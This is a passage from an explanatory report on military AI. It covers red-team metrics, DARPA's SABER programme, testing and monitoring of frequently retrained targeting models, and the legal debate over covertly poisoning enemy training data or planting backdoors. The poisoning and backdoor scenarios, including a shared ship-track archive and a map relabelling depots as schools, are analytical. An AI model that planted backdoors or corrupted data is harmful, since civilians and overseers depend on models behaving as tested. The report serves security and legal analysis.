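$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. The goal is to raise $R$ by 40 percent between the first and fourth experiments. Take a vehicle that averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 15 under attack, with $T$ and $C$ both at 0.5 and equal weights. The red team could reach the goal by slowing the vehicle to 5 kilometres an hour. It could also leave the speed at 15 and halve the time and cost, so the three parts are more informative than $R$ alone.

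In January 2026, DARPA's *SABER* page gave no results and still described the security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown. The next public step was a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* gives a schedule with four months of preparation before the two exercises. If that schedule started with the contract in February, the drone exercise would end around December 2027.

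SABER may prove more useful against evasion than against poisoning. Bastian's list of weak points includes staging a scene to poison training data, breaking into a database and altering the model directly. But the exercises use already developed systems, and a full test of poisoning would require their developers to retrain them on tampered data. The published plan does not describe this step. A red team also cannot try every possible trigger on a finished model, so it would need the inspection tools described earlier to look for backdoors.

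### A new model every week

The Pentagon's manual requires testing to keep pace with model development. This is hard when engineers can retrain a model in days. If an army wants 300 trials without a failure in each of 12 combinations of sensor, season and terrain, every version needs 3,600 trials. Approval of the old version doesn't carry over because, according to the manual, even two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

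Comparing the new version of a model with the old one on the same images saves a lot of label checking. If the two give different answers on only 30 of 2,000 images, an expert can find out which did better by checking just those 30 labels. If the new version is right on 20 of them and the old one on ten, the new version has gained half a percentage point, but its ten new errors might all be tanks under camouflage nets, so somebody should look at them. The comparison can't detect errors that both versions make.

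Test sets also become less reliable with reuse. If engineers test 20 versions of a model on the same 400 images, each version has a true accuracy of 90 percent, and chance affects each score independently, the best will score about 93 percent. Repeatedly choosing the version with the highest score gradually fits the model to the test set. Withholding the images from developers slows this but does not stop it as long as they learn the scores.

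Monitoring a deployed model can take weeks to reveal a fault. Suppose analysts check 20 random detections a week, and the share of errors doubles from 10 to 20 percent. If they raise the alarm at 16 or more errors in 100 checks, they have an 87 percent chance of catching the change, and a 4 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. But 100 checks take five weeks, and with weekly retraining they would cover five different models. To test each model equally well, the analysts would need to check 100 detections a week. They would also need to check some frames in which the model reported nothing, since missed targets do not appear among its detections.

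Some programmes may have no monitoring. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may change.

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the army's networks, reviews its software agents daily and weekly, retrains them when necessary and gives them more independence in steps. Its commander told a conference in October that a person still oversees all the agents' work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). The 2024 manual gives little guidance on such agents if they run on language models, because it excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

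### Cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to assess independently how weapons perform in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, calling some of its functions redundant and projecting savings of 300 million dollars a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* gives a higher starting count of 118 civilian employees and reports that the order also ended the Institute for Defense Analyses' technical support for the office. GAO found that the loss of this support disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months.

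The cuts directly affected AI testing. One of the two directorates that the office abolished handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That directorate's acting head had been a sponsor of *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024), a project on testing systems that keep changing. The office's remaining staff told GAO that they lack expertise in areas including electronic warfare. The office is also one of SABER's partners, so it may have fewer people to turn the programme's methods into routine tests. However, its cyber assessment team was almost back to full size by January, with nine posts, down from ten.

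The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some of this drop came from programmes finishing testing, being cancelled or being merged, rather than from the cuts. The gap in oversight is wider for programmes on a fast-track route for fielding prototypes, where the office oversees only 15 of about 110. Its staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid testing. GAO concluded that weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not report a case of this happening.

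The Responsible AI Division, a separate Pentagon team, is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

Outsiders can also see less since the testing office took its annual reports off its public website in 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a picture of American weaknesses from them, while critics saw an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The official's worry is reasonable for target recognition, since an enemy who knew that a model fails on thermal images at dusk would move tanks at dusk. That justifies withholding particular findings,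 but the office removed reports that had been public for years, and anyone may already have copied them.

### Speed against longer tests

Hegseth has defended faster fielding as accepting more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce risk in combat. The argument is strong for recognition models because they go out of date while awaiting approval. Suppose the current version finds 60 percent of enemy tanks, a new one finds 75 percent, and 50 tanks a week pass in front of the cameras. Over eight weeks of testing, the current version would miss 60 more tanks than the new one would have. But if the new version has a hidden fault, finds only 20 percent, and is fielded at once, it would miss 160 more tanks than the current one if nobody noticed for eight weeks. By this count, immediate fielding is better unless the chance of such a fault is above 27 percent.

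The calculation changes if the fault is a backdoor. An enemy could save the trigger for an offensive with ten times as many tanks, and immediate fielding would be worse if the chance of a backdoor were above about 4 percent. The calculation also ignores false alarms. If they lead to strikes on occupied houses, finding more tanks does not make up for the harm. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that effective testing helps the military manage such risks and helps operators understand a system's limits. Operators who know those limits can also use a new model sooner for the tasks it does well.

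Armies can shorten the delay by running a new version on live video alongside the approved one, without showing crews its answers. In a system that handles 100,000 drone feeds a month, like Ukraine's, this quickly tests the model on the current season and the enemy's current equipment. The test would not reveal a trigger that the enemy is holding back, and people still have to verify the labels. Before anyone relies on the new version to choose strike targets, crews could use it to search recorded video, where an analyst has time to check each detection.

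## The law and strategy of corrupting an enemy's data

Backdoors in machine-learning models are hard to find, which gives an army a reason to plant them in an enemy's models. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed doing so in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). The article appeared in Articles of War, an online forum of the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. The views are Conti's own and not US policy.

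### The case for covert poisoning

Conti's premise is that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. If American agents corrupted the training data, enemy drones might misidentify American vehicles. Conti claims only that poisoning could make such errors more likely, using few American resources while forcing an enemy to spend considerable resources trying to detect it. The enemy might also lose faith in its software and return to slower human decisions.

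The legal basis is Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US government openly acknowledging its role. The president must approve the action in a formal finding, and Congress must receive notice. An intelligence agency would lead the operation, with technical help from the Pentagon, and could start it in peacetime. In Conti's view, the surest method, though also the hardest and riskiest, is to recruit an engineer inside the enemy's AI programme.

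Two of the claimed benefits conflict. A backdoor is useful only while the enemy doesn't know about it, but the enemy will stop trusting its software only if it suspects something is wrong. Once it does, it can retrain on older data. Conti also acknowledges that the United States is particularly vulnerable to the same tactic because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data, and that an enemy whose corrupted system killed civilians could blame the United States.

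Title 50 determines only who in the US government may approve such an operation. In *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen considered whether international law would allow the United States to sabotage China's AI data in peacetime. They thought poisoning the data was unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids, but could be unlawful intervention if it coerced China in matters that states may decide for themselves. They found no rule against cyber sabotage as such, and said they were not advocating it.

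Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) that there is a gap in the law of war. Most poisoning takes place before a conflict, when that law does not yet apply, and later harm does not make it apply retroactively. White looks for a legal restraint in the Martens Clause, which invokes "the principles of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover, but accepts that the orthodox view confines the clause to armed conflict.

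### Poison in a shared data set

*The Data Is the Target* (Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, November 2026) explains that software that advises commanders works better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to mix secret reports with commercial and public information. It warns that an army trying only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, harm civilians and escalate a conflict. One of its examples is a Chinese ship that American troops nearly boarded. Nobody has reported that an enemy poisoned the data in that case, so it is evidence of what a false belief can lead to, whatever its origin.

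A public archive of ship movements is a good test of both arguments. Suppose the United States wants an enemy navy's software to ignore American supply ships, so it adds thousands of false tracks to the archive to make the ships' movements look like fishing. Suppose also that 200 civilian organisations, such as insurers, ports and coastguards, train models on the archive, and that each model, including the navy's, has a 5 percent chance of ending up faulty. The operation would probably fail against the navy but would spoil ten civilian models on average.

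Conti's answer would be a backdoor whose trigger appears only in clearly defined military situations, so that civilian models rarely show the fault. However, a trigger does not protect users who consult the archive directly rather than train models on it. If the false tracks fill a shipping lane with fishing boats, and 300 merchant ships a month each make a six-hour detour at a running cost of 40,000 dollars a day per ship, their owners lose 3 million dollars a month.

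A poisoned map could do worse harm. An army might relabel 20 ammunition depots as schools on a public map that also shows 400 real schools, knowing that enemy software checks targets against the map. Once the enemy discovers a few of the depots, it may stop trusting the label, although 95 percent of the places marked as schools are schools. Children in the real schools would then be in more danger than if the army had left the map alone.

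Whether corrupting an enemy's data starts or widens a war probably depends on the damage it causes. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that effects on the ground, rather than the use of AI itself, drive escalation, but that AI leaves more room for miscalculation. On that view, diverting merchant ships is unlikely to provoke a military response, but sinking a neutral coastguard vessel that a poisoned model misclassified as a warship could.

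Conti's plan works best against a closed military training set, which few civilians use and only an insider can reach. Bresnick and Probasco's warning applies mainly to public data, which is much easier to poison. An attacker would therefore struggle to achieve both the low cost and the careful targeting that Conti promises.

### Ruses and perfidy

The main treaty on these questions in wartime is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but many of its rules bind all states as customary law. Article 37 permits ruses such as camouflage and false information. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy, which means leading them to believe that the law protects them or someone else, with the intent to betray that belief.

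Poisoning a model so that it mistakes a tank for an army truck is a ruse, because the law does not protect army trucks. It is less clear whether making a model classify soldiers as civilians or Red Cross staff is perfidy. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, preferred to read Article 37 as protecting only human beings from deception, since a machine only executes its programming. The case for perfidy would be stronger if an operator saw the false label and called off a strike. The attacker's intention also matters, because someone who wants the model to output anything except "soldier" may not know that it will output "civilian".

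Two years later, Kwik, White and Dora Velenczei argued in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026) that deceiving a machine can be perfidy. In their example, uncrewed vehicles broadcast humanitarian codes, the enemy's software holds fire, and the vehicles then launch drones that cause human casualties. They say the software has relied on the signal in the sense that matters for perfidy. If the law allowed this deception, armies that programmed their weapons to spare medical convoys would be the easiest to exploit, and would have a reason to ignore such signals. Their reading is the better one, since the rule exists to keep real ambulances safe.

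Article 37 still covers only deception that leads to human harm, so marking a depot as a school would probably not breach it unless the army exploited the enemy's restraint to kill, injure or capture someone. Article 38 forbids misuse of the red cross emblem, but it is unclear whether this includes a burst of radio noise that only software classifies as a medical convoy. Kwik was inclined to think that making a model detect imaginary civilians on a roof does not amount to using human shields, because no real civilians are in danger.

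### Whether poisoning is an attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". If poisoning is an attack, its planners must not proceed when they expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and they must take precautions to reduce any harm. If it is not an attack, they must still direct it at military objectives and take constant care to spare civilians, but they do not have to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

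States disagree on what counts as an "attack". Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found 24 states that mention the term in their published positions. Six, including Britain, Denmark and Israel, broadly require physical harm or effects like those of a physical weapon. Twelve take a wider view, including Colombia and Slovenia, whose 2025 positions refer to loss of functionality, meaning that a system stops doing its job. The other six have not taken a side.

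Even the wider view may not cover a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor works normally most of the time. Pakistan's position comes closer to covering one, since it includes attempts to manipulate data that critical infrastructure needs.

Kwik proposes judging an operation by the harm its author intends or can foresee. The table applies this test to invented cases.

| Intended effect | Example | Is the poisoner attacking? |
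|---|---|---|
| Strikes on the model's own side | It reports friendly tanks as hostile | Yes |
| Strikes on civilians | It reports buses as troop carriers | Yes |
| Wasted shots | It reports barns and houses as tanks | If harm is foreseeable |
| Missed targets | It reports marked tanks as trucks | Usually not |
| General unreliability | Random wrong labels lower its accuracy | If harm is foreseeable |

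Kwik considers ordinary poisoning less likely to qualify than a backdoor. Months may pass before the enemy uses the model, and the poisoner can't know where that will happen. With a backdoor, the poisoner largely controls when and where the errors occur.

### Who answers for a strike on civilians

If an enemy displays a trigger beside a market and a drone with a backdoor fires into the crowd, the enemy is the attacker under Kwik's test and may be guilty of a war crime. If the drone instead fired because someone had added random wrong labels to its training data a year earlier, its owner would normally be the attacker. The owner must take precautions in both cases because one side's violations do not release the other from its duties, but Kwik limits this responsibility to manipulation the owner could have foreseen and identified.

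Other experts put less of the burden on the poisoner. The *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding statement of the law by a group of specialists, transfers responsibility to someone who interferes with a weapon to choose its targets or who intends it to strike indiscriminately, but not to someone who merely foresees indiscriminate strikes. The legal scholar William Boothby calls redirecting an enemy's fire a "parry" that does not make the defender an attacker. Kwik objects that the weapon's owner often cannot detect the manipulation, in which case nobody would be taking precautions to protect civilians.

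Kwik cites the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. In Boothby's view, only Germany was attacking. Under Kwik's test, Britain could also have had an attacker's duties if its officials foresaw that the bombs would fall on homes.

If data had been poisoned, a court would also need proof of who caused the error. An army that kept no record of where its training images came from might be unable to show that an enemy had supplied the ones that caused the fatal error.

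### Whether data are an object

Article 52 forbids attacks on civilian objects. If data are objects, altering civilian records can break this rule even when nothing physical is damaged. Biggio and Kastelic count 11 states with a position on whether data are objects. Seven, including France, Germany and Colombia, say they are. Denmark and Israel say they are not, because they understand objects to be visible and tangible. Two states want further study.

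The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that leaving out essential civilian data, such as medical and bank records, would create a serious gap in protection. In July 2026, it urged states at a new UN forum on digital security to discuss the matter further and pointed to forthcoming guidance, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

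In the ship-tracking example, the seven states' view would protect civilian tracks and let an attacker alter only records that contribute effectively to military action. Under the Danish and Israeli view, the records have no such protection, and the question is whether false tracks could foreseeably harm people or physical objects, such as by causing a collision.

Training data are also hard to classify under the French position, which focuses on content data and judges operations against program data by their effect on infrastructure (Schmitt, 2024). A labelled photograph in an archive is content data, but training uses it to determine how a program behaves. Schmitt suggests that states could avoid the dispute over definitions by promising not to disrupt essential civilian services, whatever kind of data or equipment those services use.

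Treating data as an object could sometimes favour poisoning. Under Article 57, an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Biggio and Kastelic reason that this may require targeting the data in a data centre rather than the building. But a planner who cannot predict whether poisoning will work would struggle to show that it offers a similar advantage to bombing.

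### Checking targets when the data are poor

Article 57 also requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time available. In the earlier example of 1,000 target records left unchecked for a decade, 96 were wrong. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare each record with a recent image, ten analysts could check them all in about three working days. If they caught nine errors in ten, about ten would remain. Three days of checking is hard to call infeasible when a campaign is planned months ahead, but it would be infeasible before a strike on a rocket launcher that appeared ten minutes ago.

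The check has to use a different source from the one in doubt. Santoro (2026) points out in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* that, in the case of the Minab strike, a person reading the outdated database would have reached the same wrong conclusion as a machine.

Commanders must also watch for signs of poisoning once a system is in use, according to a panel discussion among legal experts summarised in Major Emily Bobenrieth's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* (Articles of War, 2025). Commanders can be criminally liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against violations by their subordinates.

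### Legal review after retraining

Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An army can carry out this review in good faith and still approve a model with a backdoor. Kwik argues that approving a model built from carelessly collected data could breach this duty, but missing a sophisticated backdoor after taking all reasonable steps would be easier to defend.

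Some military software may not receive a legal review. Bobenrieth notes that US policy requires one for weapons, but that the Pentagon's law-of-war manual does not count every cyber capability as a weapon. A chatbot that helps an analyst describe targets might fall outside the policy, even though its errors, like a faulty drone's, could lead to a mistaken strike.

The treaty does not specify when a retrained model becomes a new weapon. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Opinio Juris, 2026) identifies this as an open question because suppliers keep updating and retraining military AI after delivery. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, by barristers at Pump Court Chambers, argues that an update can make a system legally new if it changes how the system selects or engages targets. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a review of purchases and intended modifications, which could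 include retraining.

If a model is retrained every week, a full legal review of each version would be as impractical as a full test. Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and targeting software no longer recognises them. An update might then have to reach the front within hours.

Such an update also changes which civilians are at risk. A model that has learned to look for tanks covered in tyres may mistake a lorry carrying tyres to a scrapyard for a tank. Lawyers could agree in advance that engineers may release a small update without a full review if it passes set tests, including one on civilian lorries with unusual loads. Updates that added a new class of target or used data from a new source would still go back to the lawyers. The tests would also need to check for backdoors, because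 an enemy can slip poisoned images into a routine batch as easily as into a major one.
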